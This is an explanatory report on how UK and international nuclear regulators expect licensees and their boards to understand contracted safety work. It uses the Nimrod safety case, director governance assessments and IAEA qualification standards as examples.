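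ONR can also act on poor supervision under general health and safety law. In April 2025, contractors supervised by Sellafield Ltd were replacing steel ropes on an overhead crane at the Sellafield site when the ropes came loose and fell. Nobody was hurt and there was no radiological risk. ONR served an improvement notice under the Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations, rather than under Condition 26, for inadequate supervision (ONR, 2026).

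### What has changed since 2025

The latest guidance leaves the system largely unchanged. ONR's January 2026 revision of its Condition 12 guide simplified the format without changing the intended outcomes, and its April 2026 update of *LC 36* made minor changes for clarity. Both guides quote essentially the same conditions as the 2017 handbook.

The government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce made recommendations in November 2025, but they had not changed the duties in Conditions 12 and 36 by the time ONR reissued the guides. If the government's response calls for changes to the standard conditions, ONR could probably make them without a new Act of Parliament.

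## The UK licensee as intelligent customer and owner of its safety case

A nuclear licensee can hire contractors to maintain its plant, redesign its equipment and write much of its safety case. Even if every contractor is a suitably qualified and experienced person (SQEP), the licensee may not understand what they have produced. ONR therefore expects the licensee to keep enough in-house expertise to act as an "intelligent customer". ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) defines this as the ability to recognise when work is needed, specify it, set standards for it, supervise it, and judge and accept the result.

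The duty falls on the organisation as a whole. No single manager or director has to hold all the knowledge, so a licensee could in principle meet most of the duty through staff several levels below the board.

### Why a licensee cannot buy all its expertise

The legal reason is that the licensee remains responsible for a contractor's work, even if it cannot follow the contractor's reasoning.

The licensee also needs to understand its safety case because the people operating the plant make decisions every day that depend on it, such as whether to keep a reactor running while a pump is out for repair. The consultant who did the relevant analysis may have finished three years ago and moved to another firm.

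ONR says that decisions about contractors contributed directly to events at the Flamanville and Olkiluoto reactor construction projects in France and Finland, and to the explosions at the Buncefield oil depot in 2005 and on Deepwater Horizon in 2010. It does not explain what went wrong in each case, so these are illustrations more than evidence. Metropolitan Edison's dependence on its reactor's supplier is a better-documented example.

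ONR wrote the guide for its inspectors, and the legal force behind it comes from the licence conditions, including those on competence, supervision and organisational capability. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association similarly expects a licensee to always have enough competent staff in-house to understand its safety case and how the plant actually works.

### Core capability, design authority and intelligent customer

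A licensee's core safety capability is the knowledge, experience and staff it needs to keep control of safety at all times. This capability is part of the nuclear baseline and includes engineers, safety case specialists, operators and managers. ONR regards direct employment as generally the most secure arrangement. It also accepts staff seconded from a parent company, provided the parent cannot take them back without arrangements for continuity.

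Embedded contractors can count too. They come from outside firms but go through the licensee's own training and work under its procedures much as employees do. They can even act as the intelligent customer. This is a practical concession, but one contractor's staff may end up judging another's work. ONR expects the licensee to justify the balance between employees and others.

The design authority is the part of the core capability that understands why the plant is designed as it is. Under ONR's *Design Authority Capability* (2025), it should know the research behind the design, the plant's operating limits, and the calculations that support them. It should be able to reproduce those calculations if necessary, normally with the original designer's help. It can reject a proposed change to the plant and can recommend that operations stop.

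The operations department normally owns the safety case, the argument that the plant is safe, because ONR wants the people directly responsible for safety to own it. The design authority can refuse changes that would undermine the safety case, and it should be independent of operations, which wants to keep the plant running.

Few licensees can employ a specialist in every component. The design authority may assign detailed knowledge of some systems to a "responsible designer", often the company that designed them, but it must still know enough to understand that company's work. The design authority also needs a plan in case the company goes bankrupt or a competitor buys it, since a nuclear plant can easily outlast its suppliers.

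Intelligent customer capability is the ability to oversee any bought-in work that may affect safety. The design authority has some of this capability. So do the people who buy maintenance, training or computer systems, whose posts should each appear on the nuclear baseline. The amount of oversight can vary with the risk.

### Buying a safety analysis

A licensee wants to replace the two emergency cooling pumps at its power station. Its safety case includes the claim that the fuel will stay under water if a relief valve sticks open, even if only one pump works. The licensee hires a consultancy to find out whether the claim will still be true with the new pumps.

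First, somebody at the station has to notice that the pumps matter to the claim. If the purchasing department treats them as a routine replacement, nobody will order an analysis. The station's staff then write the specification, which should cover the faults to consider, the condition of the plant when they occur, and what counts as success. They compare the bids on technical quality. They should be able to explain to an inspector why they chose the consultancy, and show that its analysts are as competent as the licensee's own staff would need to be to do the same job.

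While the work is under way, the staff check the consultancy's method, data and assumptions. In this invented and much simplified case, the stuck valve lets out 50 kg of water a second. One new pump would be enough at the manufacturer's catalogue flow of 60 kg a second, but the station's engineers expect only 40 because they know their pipework is narrower than the manufacturer assumed. With one pump running, the reactor would lose a net 10 kg of water a second, or 600 kg a minute.

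A person can find this error with a subtraction and some knowledge of the pipes, without being able to run the consultancy's computer model. ONR accepts that a licensee may not have the depth of knowledge to do the detailed analysis itself, but the licensee's staff need to know enough to challenge the people who can.

The station orders larger pumps, and according to the revised analysis, one is enough as long as the tank supplying it is at least two-thirds full. The staff have to understand this limitation before they accept the work. They also have to turn it into an operating limit and make sure the control room operators know about it. The licensee should be able to lead the presentation of the argument to ONR, and if an inspector asks why the tank has to be two-thirds full, its own staff should be able to answer without relying on the consultant.

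A licensee can fail as an intelligent customer even when its paperwork is in order. If a project manager checks only that the report arrived on time, within budget and with the right signatures, the wrong flow rate stays in the analysis and the operators never hear about the tank, with no consequences until a valve sticks.

### From tenant to licensee

Tradebe Inutec, which treats radioactive waste at Winfrith in Dorset, had to show ONR that it could take on these responsibilities. It had worked there for 22 years as a tenant of the site's licensee, Magnox, which had overall responsibility for nuclear safety. Magnox was decommissioning the rest of the site and would eventually leave.

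Cárdenas Lopez, the company's safety director, writes in the conference paper *Moving from tenant to nuclear licence holder* (2019) that the company started work on its application in earnest in 2014 and submitted it in April 2016. The company expected the process to take two years, but it took nearly three, partly because the company also had to buy the land. The assessment used many hundreds of days of the regulator's time.

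The company's systems and procedures already followed the licence conditions, because Magnox's licence had required it. The larger change was that the company alone would be accountable if they were wrong. It restructured its board so that executive and independent directors outnumbered the other non-executives, to show that it could act independently of its parent. It also made the site's managing director directly responsible for the licence. ONR inspected the company's knowledge and competence, among other things, and had to repeat some inspections in the final year because the process had taken so long.

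In February 2019 the company received the first licence ONR had granted to an operating facility in 15 years. ONR's *Nuclear site licence granted for Winfrith site* (2019) explains that the assessment focused on matters important to nuclear safety and on areas where responsibilities were changing. That focus makes sense because the company was a tenant with a long record at the site.

Cárdenas Lopez wrote as an officer of the company, and her paper covers land, permits and meetings in much more detail than how the company's staff judge a contractor's work. It is reasonable evidence that ONR examines an organisation's knowledge before licensing it, but weak evidence of how good that knowledge has to be. This matters particularly for smaller licensees, which ONR expects to have a strong intelligent customer capability because they rely on their suppliers. ONR may also look further down their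 supply chain, or into their parent company, than it would for a large licensee.

When a company builds a new power station, the reactor's vendor may at first have most of the knowledge of the design. ONR accepts this, but it does not let the company count the vendor's experts as part of its own core capability. It also wants a plan for transferring their knowledge to the company as the project moves from design to construction and operation. Even at the start, the new licensee has to be able to question the vendor.

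### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably escaped during air-to-air refuelling and reached a very hot pipe. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an inquiry into the accident. Much of its report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concerns a safety case that the Ministry of Defence had commissioned to find this kind of danger.

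The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the safety case, and the ministry's project team for the aircraft carried out the last. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The Review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, criticises all three parties.

BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how much it had left undone. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge without proper supervision. The team signed off the reports without reading them carefully, and QinetiQ signed them off without reading any of them.

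The project team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and classed the risk of fire as "tolerable". Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the danger and prevented the loss of the aircraft. He wrote that the team had "outsourced its thinking". Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes the Review's description of the ministry's monitoring of BAE Systems as the "antonym of intelligent".

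Much of this supports ONR's approach. The ministry failed at two of the stages in ONR's definition, supervising the work and judging the result. A second outside company did not make up for the ministry's inattention, which is relevant to AI developers that rely on outside evaluators. Anyone who had read the reports properly could have discovered that 40% of the hazards were still open, even without being an expert on aircraft fires.

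Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, told a nuclear industry audience that the manufacturer had done the whole safety case. By the Nimrod Review's account, though, the ministry's own project team made the final mistake when it classified the fire risk. Keeping that decision in-house did not help, because the team did not understand the hazard and, like almost everyone involved, assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway.

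Haddon-Cave recommended that the armed forces write their safety cases in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Very few of the staff at the Nimrod's home base had known its safety case existed. He also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that the people writing them would look for dangers rather than try to prove there were none.

Haddon-Cave's position goes further than that of ONR, which lets contractors write a safety case if the licensee can judge it. The argument for it is that people learn a plant's weaknesses by writing about them. He cited a railway inspector's evidence to the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash that using consultants to produce safety cases was "completely ineffective". But a small waste company can hardly employ its own earthquake specialist, and an outsider may notice something that the staff have stopped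 seeing. ONR's position seems more workable, but it makes checking the work a demanding job.

The Nimrod is only one case, and the ministry differed from a nuclear licensee because it oversaw the airworthiness of its own aircraft. The Review called for an independent authority to do this instead. ONR might have asked the project team questions that nobody asked in 2004. But a regulator reads only a sample of what it receives, so it could also have accepted a tidy report.

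Haddon-Cave's complaints about length apply to the nuclear industry too. He thought consultants padded safety cases partly to justify their invoices. In 2025 the government's nuclear taskforce found safety cases increasingly long, technical and complex, and in March 2026 the government accepted all 47 of its recommendations, according to 39 Essex Chambers. ONR's *Positive progress made on nuclear taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* (2026) reports that senior executives from nuclear sites have since committed to simpler safety cases. A shorter safety case should be easier for a licensee to understand and own, unless the cuts remove assumptions its staff need to check.

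### How much has to reach the board

ONR calls the board the "ultimate" intelligent customer for work done on the licensee's behalf. Directors should own the company's policy on what it buys and what it does itself, monitor how well contractors' work is going, and examine any proposal to outsource important activities or make a large cut in the core capability. ONR also looks for evidence that directors have had suitable training for this role. It does not say how long the training should last or what directors should be able to do afterwards, whereas a senior reactor operator's training has stated objectives and a test.

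Directors need to know whether anyone in the company could tell if a consultant had got the flow rate of a pump wrong, but they do not need to know the flow rate themselves. A senior officer with no engineering background could have asked how many hazards in the Nimrod safety case were still open and who had read the reports, and honest answers would have stopped the sign-off.

Later the answer would have been that the remaining risks were tolerable, and only someone who understands the hazard can question that. If no director understands it, the board has to hear from someone who does. This is a good reason for ONR to want the head of the design authority to report to the board, directly or through an executive director, so that bad news does not have to pass through the department that runs the plant.

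An organisation's most senior leaders make some of the relevant decisions. While the Nimrod safety case was being prepared, the part of the ministry that supported the aircraft was trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years, and the Review singled out two successive chiefs of that part of the ministry for criticism. A licensee's board makes similar choices when it sets a budget. If it saves money by losing the engineers who check contractors' work, the contractors' reports will still arrive on time, and the directors may not notice the difference for years.

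## What the UK regulator expects of a licensee's board

A board can weaken a licensee's understanding of its own safety case by cutting a budget, so ONR assesses boards as well as engineers. Its expectations apply to more senior people than any of the NRC's qualification requirements do, but they are much less specific than the standards for people who run the plant. A new director does not have to hold a licence, pass an examination or have a minimum length of service.

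Stenhoff's *Corporate Governance for Safety* (2023) set out ONR's guidance to inspectors on assessing a board. ONR had concluded from accidents abroad and incidents at British sites that other business can distract experienced and otherwise competent directors from their company's most serious hazards. It therefore wants to know how much time directors spend on safety, as well as how much they understand. A conference paper of the same name by Shaw (2024) added advice from his experience as an ONR inspector.

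The 2023 guide, NS-TAST-GD-104, was due for review in February 2026, and the version now in force is most likely a 2026 reissue under the same number. ONR's licensing guidance of April 2026 cites guide 104 with a 2026 date. ONR's *Safety leadership*, a companion guide, cited the governance guide as number 108 in February 2026, but that is probably a slip, because its previous issue also used 104. The reissue may differ from the 2023 text in details such as how often inspectors assess a board. Another revision could follow, because the guide builds on ONR's safety assessment principles, and 39 Essex Chambers reports that ONR expected to publish a new edition of those in December 2026.

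### How the licence conditions apply to directors

Arguably, a director who votes to delay replacing emergency pumps is performing a duty that may affect safety, so the competence standard in Condition 12 would apply to her even if she never enters the control room. Under the 2023 guide, a licensee should make clear how its arrangements for competence, and for training under Condition 10, apply to board members. The licensee should also make clear how the board gets advice from the nuclear safety committee and how it makes sure that the company has enough money and staff to operate safely.

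That leaves the licensee a lot of discretion. For an instrument engineer, the licensee lists the competences the post requires and tests her against them. The guide has no such list for directors, and under it the board's members should demonstrate their understanding collectively, so one director's knowledge of reactors can make up for another's ignorance. This is sensible, since a board also needs people who understand finance and law, but it makes it hard to call any particular director unqualified.

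ONR expects new directors to go through a comprehensive induction, so that they know the site and its hazards well enough to make informed decisions. It also asks how they keep their knowledge up to date. Neither the guide nor Shaw specifies a length for the induction or a test at the end.

ONR comes closest to an experience requirement in *Safety leadership*. It says effective senior leaders know what good safety performance looks like because they have worked in operations with high standards or had direct exposure to them. Those operations do not have to be nuclear, and a few well-chosen visits might count as exposure.

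Most of that guide is about behaviour. Inspectors consider whether leaders explain the reasons for safety decisions, challenge assumptions and report their own mistakes. Licensees should consider this behaviour when selecting and promoting leaders, and assess it periodically, for example by asking the people who work for them. ONR made safety leadership a priority in 2021/22 after connecting it with deficiencies in companies' safety and security culture, as Shaw explains in an earlier paper. Behaviour is easier to observe than understanding, but a director could visit the plant every month and thank people for reporting mistakes without knowing what the safety case assumes about the pumps.

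### Who should sit on the board

When ONR grants a licence, it expects the board to have an "appropriate mix" of executives and non-executives. All directors should be competent for the role and put the licensee's interests first. Representatives of the parent company or joint-venture shareholders should not dominate the board. ONR does not prescribe the numbers. In Shaw's experience, a typical board has an independent chair, a chief executive, a finance director, several non-executives and occasionally a chief operations officer. The chief executive may therefore be the only director whose daily work involves the plant.

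ONR encourages licensees to adopt the principles of the UK Corporate Governance Code, which is written for listed companies. Under the 2018 edition, at least half the board, excluding the chair, should be independent non-executives. Suppose an investment fund and an engineering group jointly own a power station whose board has a chair and eight other members. At least four of the eight should be independent. If two others are executives, at most two seats remain for the owners. If the owners held four seats instead, they would need only one more vote to carry any decision.

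The owners' seats are limited because the owners pay for safety repairs, while much of the benefit goes to the people who live nearby. If a £40 million repair would make an accident less likely, a director whom an owner appointed, and may later promote, has a reason to think mainly about the cost. An independent director has less at stake but depends more on what the executives tell her.

### Nuclear experience and outsiders

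Shaw thinks expertise from other industries should always supplement that of directors with nuclear qualifications or experience, and never replace it. ONR recognises the value of outside expertise and encourages diversity of thinking on boards.

A good case can be made for appointing directors from outside the nuclear industry. People who have spent their careers in one industry tend to share its assumptions. The people responsible for the Nimrod, for example, took 30 years of service as proof that the aircraft was safe. ONR inspectors look for six boardroom failings that Gerry Brown and Randall Peterson describe in a book on corporate disasters. In one, directors go along with the group and keep legitimate concerns to themselves, and in another, the board lacks an important kind of knowledge or background. A board of nuclear engineers seems more prone to the first failing, and a board of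 financiers to the second. A director from the chemical industry may also have seen what happens when a company lets its maintenance backlog grow.

Shaw cites Boeing to support his view, but it is a poor example of what technical knowledge at the top can prevent. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive when two 737 Max airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, was an aerospace engineer. After the crashes, critics accused the board of neglecting safety. In 2024 the company appointed Kelly Ortberg, who has a degree in mechanical engineering, to succeed an accountant as chief executive. The president of Emirates, a large customer, had called for a strong engineer in the job.

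Shaw also counted how often the word "safety" appeared in Boeing's annual reports, and found it between five and ten times a year before the crashes and 82 times in the 2019 report. He takes this as a sign of what had been on the directors' minds. It also shows how quickly a company can change what it publishes, so inspectors have reason to treat a licensee's statements about its values with some caution.

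The Nimrod case illustrates the better argument for Shaw's position, which is that an outsider can ask good questions, but at least one director should be able to judge the answers. ONR has not said how many such directors are enough, and it would have little evidence for choosing a number. Research it commissioned in 2023 found that nobody had yet established how good governance leads to good safety performance.

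### What the parent company may not do

A parent company can set strategy, oversee business planning and monitor its subsidiary's results, but it should not take over running the plant day to day. Above all, Stenhoff writes, the licensee must have the autonomy to shut down, stop operations or do anything else that safety requires "without recourse to the parent company".

Suppose engineers find a crack in a cooling pipe on a January evening, when electricity is expensive. The licensee must be able to shut the reactor down that night and tell its owner afterwards. If the company's rules required the owner's agreement to any outage costing more than £5 million, ONR would have grounds to object, even if the owner had never refused.

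The parent's control of funding should not prevent the licensee from meeting its safety obligations, including paying for eventual decommissioning. The parent also should not be able to remove technical staff the licensee needs, unless the two have agreed on an alternative and put it in place.

Shaw thinks the danger is greatest where the licensee is the only nuclear business in a varied group, because the parent may not understand how its decisions affect a nuclear site. A group-wide hiring freeze might be harmless at a chain of warehouses but leave a power station without an engineer who can work on its shutdown circuits. An inspector who saw this would raise it with the licensee first and might then approach the parent. Shaw says such cases are rare and that the relationship with a parent often benefits safety.

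A majority shareholder can normally replace a company's directors, so a board with full authority to shut down a reactor may still hesitate if its members expect to lose their seats. ONR finds out quickly when the power to appoint directors changes hands. Under its 2026 guidance, a licensee must report any actual or proposed change in ownership of 5% or more, or a smaller one if the new owner gains the right to appoint someone to the executive board. The licensee must report within 10 days of learning of the change, and ONR then has five days to inform the government. The notice identifies the new owner but doesn't cover what its nominees know about reactors.

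### Who challenges the board's information

A board hears about its plant mostly from the executives who run it, and they have an interest in making the news sound good. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) therefore looks for boards to have other sources of advice.

A licensee's board can consult its nuclear safety committee before making a decision, and inspectors ask how the board uses the committee. Because ONR can veto the committee's members, they face more outside scrutiny than the directors they may advise.

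A licensee may also have an internal regulator, a group of its own employees who inspect its other departments. They know the plant well, but the company pays and promotes them, so their reports are more useful if they go directly to the board rather than through the managers they criticise. The UK regulator's inspectors ask whether the company has such a group that reports to the board. A licence applicant must describe any internal regulator in its application, along with the terms of reference of its nuclear safety committee.

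People who do independent oversight can now get a professional qualification in it from the Nuclear Institute, and the Safety Directors Forum's *Independent Oversight* (2025) was updated to mention this qualification. ONR does not require the directors who read their reports to have a comparable one.

Most licensee boards also have a subcommittee that deals with safety, often together with security and the environment. It can spend more time on a subject than the full board can. Shaw has found that these subcommittees work best when all their members are independent non-executives. He also prefers nuclear experience, so suitable members could be hard to find. Britain has few licensees, and many of the people who know reactors well have worked for one of them or for its owners. The full board remains responsible for the decisions, but the other directors may assume that the subcommittee has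 dealt with safety.

### How ONR assesses a board

ONR has a team of specialist inspectors who assess how boards govern safety. They normally do this no more than once in five years, unless one of these events gives them a reason to look sooner:

- the first grant of a licence, or relicensing
- a significant change in what the licensee does
- a change in the site's attention level, ONR's grading of how closely it needs to watch a licensee
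- a significant change in the membership of the board
- a change of ownership

Inspectors start by reading the company's accounts, strategy, health and safety policy, and policy on raising concerns. They look up each director's safety responsibilities and the terms of reference of the board's committees. They also go through past agendas to see how often safety came up, and read the papers directors received.

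They then talk to board members and to the internal regulators and auditors. The guide lists questions for these conversations. The table paraphrases five of the questions and adds invented answers that should worry an inspector.

| Subject | Question | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | How does the mix of directors ensure that the board understands safety matters? | Only the chief executive has ever worked at a nuclear plant |
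| Development | How do directors keep up their knowledge of safety? | They toured the site when they joined |
| Information | How does the board know that its safety information is reliable? | The department that runs the plant writes it and checks it |
| Risk | How prominent is a catastrophic accident among the company's principal risks? | It comes well below a fall in the price of electricity |
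| Pay | Could the bonus scheme lead people to under-report events? | Bonuses depend on the number of reportable injuries |

Finally, an inspector observes a board meeting to see how the discussion develops and whether anyone independently challenges the decisions. The company may ask the inspector to attend only the safety items. This is understandable if the directors are discussing a confidential sale, but the inspector could then miss the decision that most affects safety, which may come later, in the discussion of next year's budget. Directors may also ask more questions than usual when a regulator is present.

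### What directors should look at

The question about information is probably the most useful, because even a knowledgeable director can do little with a poor report. Shaw has seen boards receive a single red, amber or green rating for "nuclear safety". He thinks such a rating works only if directors can find out what it is based on.

Suppose an emergency pump delivered 60 kg of water a second when it was new, and the safety case requires at least 50. In successive yearly tests it delivers 59, 56 and 52. The pump has passed every test, so its rating is green, but at this rate it will fail the next one. A director who sees all four figures can ask about the decline a year before the pump breaches the safety case. Records of past injuries and failures cannot give this kind of warning by themselves. Shaw recommends that boards choose indicators that do, starting from the safety case and the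 company's risk register.

He also recommends that directors visit the site in the days before a meeting. There they can check whether an indicator matches the actual state of the equipment, and talk to workers without managers present. This is good advice, but a director with no technical background will learn more from talking to workers than from looking at equipment.

Bonuses can distort the information that reaches the board. Shaw has known companies that set targets for reducing the number of legally reportable injuries. Managers then argued at length over whether an obvious case was reportable, or encouraged injured employees to return to normal duties to keep the injury below the reporting threshold. Shaw advises boards not to link executives' pay to such figures.

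A target can also draw attention to the wrong hazard. After the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, an independent panel found that pay schemes at the company's US refineries included measures of personal safety, such as injuries to workers, but none that gave managers a significant incentive to prevent major process accidents. A nuclear licensee could make the same mistake by rewarding a reduction in slips and trips while its emergency pumps perform worse in tests.

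### What follows an assessment

Inspectors share their findings with the board as good practices and points to consider, and may suggest that the directors use them in their own review of the board's performance. ONR's senior managers also receive the findings to use in their discussions with the company. An inspector who finds a breach of the law can take enforcement action, but Shaw says inspectors more often give advice and try to influence the board.

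This approach probably encourages directors to speak openly, and it works well with a board that wants to improve, but a complacent board can carry on without changing anything. INPO gave the chairman of Philadelphia Electric much blunter advice about Peach Bottom, and the changes he made were not enough to prevent the shutdown. ONR has legal powers that INPO lacks, but it could be difficult to prove that a board's arrangements are inadequate when the standard is an "appropriate" mix of directors. The guide does not bind the licensee, and ONR's *Technical assessment guides* states that inspectors use such guides at their discretion.

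The five-year interval between assessments is another weakness, because a non-executive who serves for four years could join and leave between two of them. Shaw notes that inspectors may have no other contact with non-executive directors. He suggests that boards invite ONR to explain the site's attention level to them in person, because the regulator's message can weaken as it passes up through the company.

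### Appointing and replacing directors

ONR does not appear to approve individual directors. Neither the 2023 guide nor Shaw's paper describes such approval, and the standard licence conditions let ONR veto duly authorised persons and members of the nuclear safety committee, but not directors. ONR judges the board as a whole when a company applies for a licence, and it can refuse the licence.

After that, ONR influences appointments mainly through Condition 36, on organisational change. It applies the condition to the board because the mix of directors and what they know can significantly affect nuclear safety. Suppose the only non-executive who has run a reactor is about to retire, and the company wants to replace her with a former bank executive. The company should assess what the board would lose, even though the organisation chart would look the same. It might decide to keep her until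 it finds another candidate with nuclear experience.

In many companies a nominations committee handles appointments under its own procedure. ONR accepts this if the procedure is broadly consistent with how the licensee controls other organisational changes. In principle, ONR could probably use its power to halt a change to stop an appointment that would leave nobody on the board who understood the plant. Shaw does not mention a case of it doing so.

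### Directors' personal liability

Directors can be personally liable for neglect, which gives them another reason to understand the plant. According to Stenhoff, recent case law confirms that a director has no defence to a charge of neglect if he arranged the company's business so that he would not hear of problems he had a duty to deal with. Shaw adds that under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, a person who contravenes a licence condition is guilty of an offence along with the licensee.

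If someone dies, prosecutors can charge the company with corporate manslaughter where failings by its senior management were a substantial element in a gross breach of its duty of care. That offence applies only to organisations, but an individual director can be charged with gross negligence manslaughter.

These laws give directors a strong reason to ask for information and to record that they asked, but do less to ensure that they understand what they receive. A director who refuses to look at the pump tests takes a legal risk. The pump would fail just the same if a director read the tests every year, saw three passes and missed the decline, but that director would probably be much harder to convict.

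## IAEA standards on leadership, management and qualification

ONR's expectations of directors apply only in Great Britain, but ONR and other regulators draw on the IAEA's standards when they write their own rules. The standards give fairly specific guidance on who should manage a plant, but much less on the people who own or govern the company that runs it.

### How the documents rank

The *Fundamental Safety Principles* are at the top of the IAEA safety standards. Below them are the safety requirements, which use "shall", and then the safety guides, which use "should" and recommend ways to meet the requirements.

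The IAEA standards become more specific from principles to requirements to guides. Principle 3 calls for effective leadership and management for safety in any organization responsible for radiation risks. One requirement based on it is that managers demonstrate leadership for safety. The matching guide recommends that managers regularly go into the workplace to observe and coach their staff, and that they explain the reasons for their safety decisions.

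The IAEA's most detailed advice on choosing plant managers is in a technical document (TECDOC), which is not part of the IAEA standards. TECDOCs collect methods and examples from particular companies and do not necessarily reflect the IAEA's views, so this advice has less authority than the standards.

### How the standards gain force

For most countries, an IAEA standard becomes binding only if the government writes it into national law. The IAEA's statute makes the standards binding only on the agency's own operations and on projects it assists.

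The Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty in force since 1996, binds its members. Article 11 requires each country to take appropriate steps to ensure that its plants have enough qualified staff, with appropriate education and training, for all safety-related work. The article does not define "qualified" or mention directors. Every three years, governments report on how they have met their obligations and question one another at a review meeting.

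A government that ignores the treaty can expect criticism at that meeting, but the treaty imposes no fines and creates no inspectorate. This resembles the pressure that American utilities put on each other through INPO, except that no international regulator can shut down a reactor, as the NRC can. Japan had been a party to the treaty for years before the accident at Fukushima.

Governments can also invite the IAEA to send an Operational Safety Review Team (OSART). Its members, many of them from plants in other countries, spend about three weeks comparing a plant's practices with the IAEA standards. They review leadership, management and training, make recommendations, and normally return after about 18 months to see what has changed. The IAEA has also done such reviews at a few head offices, including that of the French state utility, EDF. A team can come only if invited, so the companies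 that most need a review may never have one. It also cannot compel anyone to follow its advice.

In Europe the pressure is somewhat stronger. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association publishes "reference levels", requirements that its members have agreed to put into their national rules, and members check one another's progress. The reference levels on staffing and training include the expectations about in-house expertise and simulator time that ONR cites. They also require people who control changes in a plant's operating state to hold an authorization that expires. Like American licences, these authorizations are for people close to the controls.

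### What the requirements ask of senior managers

The IAEA's *Leadership and Management for Safety* (2016), known as GSR Part 2, places most of its duties on senior management. Senior managers must establish a safety policy and make the organization's goals and plans consistent with it. They are responsible for the management system and remain accountable for it even if they ask someone else to coordinate it. Managers at all levels must set safety goals and actively seek information on how well their part of the organization meets them.

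These duties concern what managers do, and a manager could carry out most of them without understanding the plant very well. GSR Part 2 defines leadership as using one's "capabilities and competences" to direct people and influence their commitment to safety, but it doesn't require leaders to pass an examination or have a minimum amount of experience.

The IAEA's *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* (2016), or SSR-2/2, comes closer to a qualification requirement. Under Requirement 4, the organization running a plant must have "competent managers and sufficient qualified personnel". The choice of adjectives may matter, because the IAEA defines competence as the ability to do a job to a specified level, and a qualification as a formal statement, following an assessment, that someone has that ability. Read literally, Requirement 4 lets the organization employ competent managers whom no one has certified.

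Requirement 7 partly closes this gap. It reserves all activities that may affect safety for "suitably qualified and competent persons", which is very close to the British SQEP standard. A plant manager's decision to restart a reactor clearly affects safety, but it is less clear whether a vote on next year's maintenance budget counts as such an activity. The same question arises under the British licence conditions.

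### Education and experience

The guide to these requirements is SSG-75, which the IAEA published in 2022 to replace NS-G-2.8, from 2002. Under SSG-75, the plant manager and heads of department should have an educational background in engineering, reactor physics or nuclear technology. They should normally have a degree, although experience and training can replace the degree where national rules allow. This is stricter than the 1971 American standard, which required no degree.

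The table gives the guide's figures for experience. "On site" includes time at a similar site.

| Post | Usual experience | Minimum at nuclear plants | Minimum on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant manager | 10–15 years, and never less than 5 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Heads of operations, maintenance, quality assurance, training and technical support | 5–8 years | 2–3 years | 6 months |
| Heads of nuclear safety and radiation protection | 4–6 years | 2–3 years | 6 months |
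| Shift supervisor | 4–6 years | 2–3 years | 1 year |
| Control room operator | 3–4 years | 2 years | 6 months |

The turbine engineer, who has eight months at a nuclear plant, would need at least 16 more months to become head of technical support under SSG-75. But the guide recommends giving the number of years less weight than the quality of the experience, the competence of the organization where the person gained it, and how much responsibility they had.

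The guide explains why a shift supervisor needs longer on the site than a head of department by distinguishing three kinds of experience. General plant experience is knowledge of how nuclear plants behave. People can gain it at several plants, and it seems to last a long time. Plant familiarity is detailed knowledge of one plant. It comes only from daily work there and fades quickly after someone leaves the job. Breadth of experience is knowledge of matters outside one's own post.

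Operators and their supervisors need familiarity most because they may have only minutes to remember where a valve is. Senior managers need more breadth because their decisions also involve matters such as company policy. This is a good reason not to apply operators' requirements to executives unchanged. A chief executive who last worked in a control room 20 years ago may still understand how reactors fail, even though she should no longer operate one.

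Companies should look for managers with proven skill in making cautious decisions that improve safety, and with the right attitudes. A group of knowledgeable staff should recommend the final choice. Training should then give managers a thorough understanding of the relevant regulations and a good overall knowledge of the plant.

The guide recommends that managers responsible for operations take part in simulator exercises every year. Those who would help manage a severe accident should learn to assess core damage, predict when key events will happen, and estimate how much the pressure would rise if hydrogen burned. Control room simulators are usually not validated for accidents this severe, so the guide also recommends classroom work, drills and other computer models.

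None of this guidance gives a figure for the chief executive or the board. The experience table stops at the plant manager.

### Choosing and assessing managers

The IAEA's most specific advice on managers is in TECDOC-1024, *Selection, competency development and assessment of nuclear power plant managers* (1998). It covers everyone from first-line managers to the plant manager and people of similar rank elsewhere in the company. According to the document, plants had often promoted good technical staff in the hope that they would also manage well, and then left them to learn by doing. It therefore concentrates on management skills.

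It suggests 13 core competences. Eleven would suit a manager in almost any large business:

- achieving results
- commercial focus
- managing change
- communication
- influence
- making decisions
- developing people
- personal characteristics, such as honesty and the ability to say no
- managing processes and projects
- attention to stakeholders
- strategic thinking

The other two are safety management and technical expertise. Safety management includes making cautious decisions even if they reduce production in the short term. To have technical expertise, managers should understand the plant's technology well enough to make good decisions and apply the results of technical analyses. Managers from outside would need "some technical development", but the document does not specify how long this should take or how to test it.

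Companies should adapt the list through a version of the systems approach to training. They start with an existing list of competences, then ask the people doing the job, read regulations and business plans, and look at where the organization performs badly. Some of the best managers check the result, and senior management approves it. A job analysis can therefore cover managers, although it produces broad competences instead of short, observable tasks. The contributors acknowledged that such competences are harder to measure objectively.

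Pennsylvania Power and Light, an American utility, tried to measure the competences of first-line managers at its Susquehanna plant. Staff and a consulting firm chose ten competences, including judgment, leadership, delegation and analysis. Candidates then went through an "assessment centre", a set of exercises that simulate the job. Six candidates discussed a set of scenarios and had to agree on what to do. Each candidate also had a difficult conversation with someone playing an employee, and worked alone through a manager's paperwork under a time limit.

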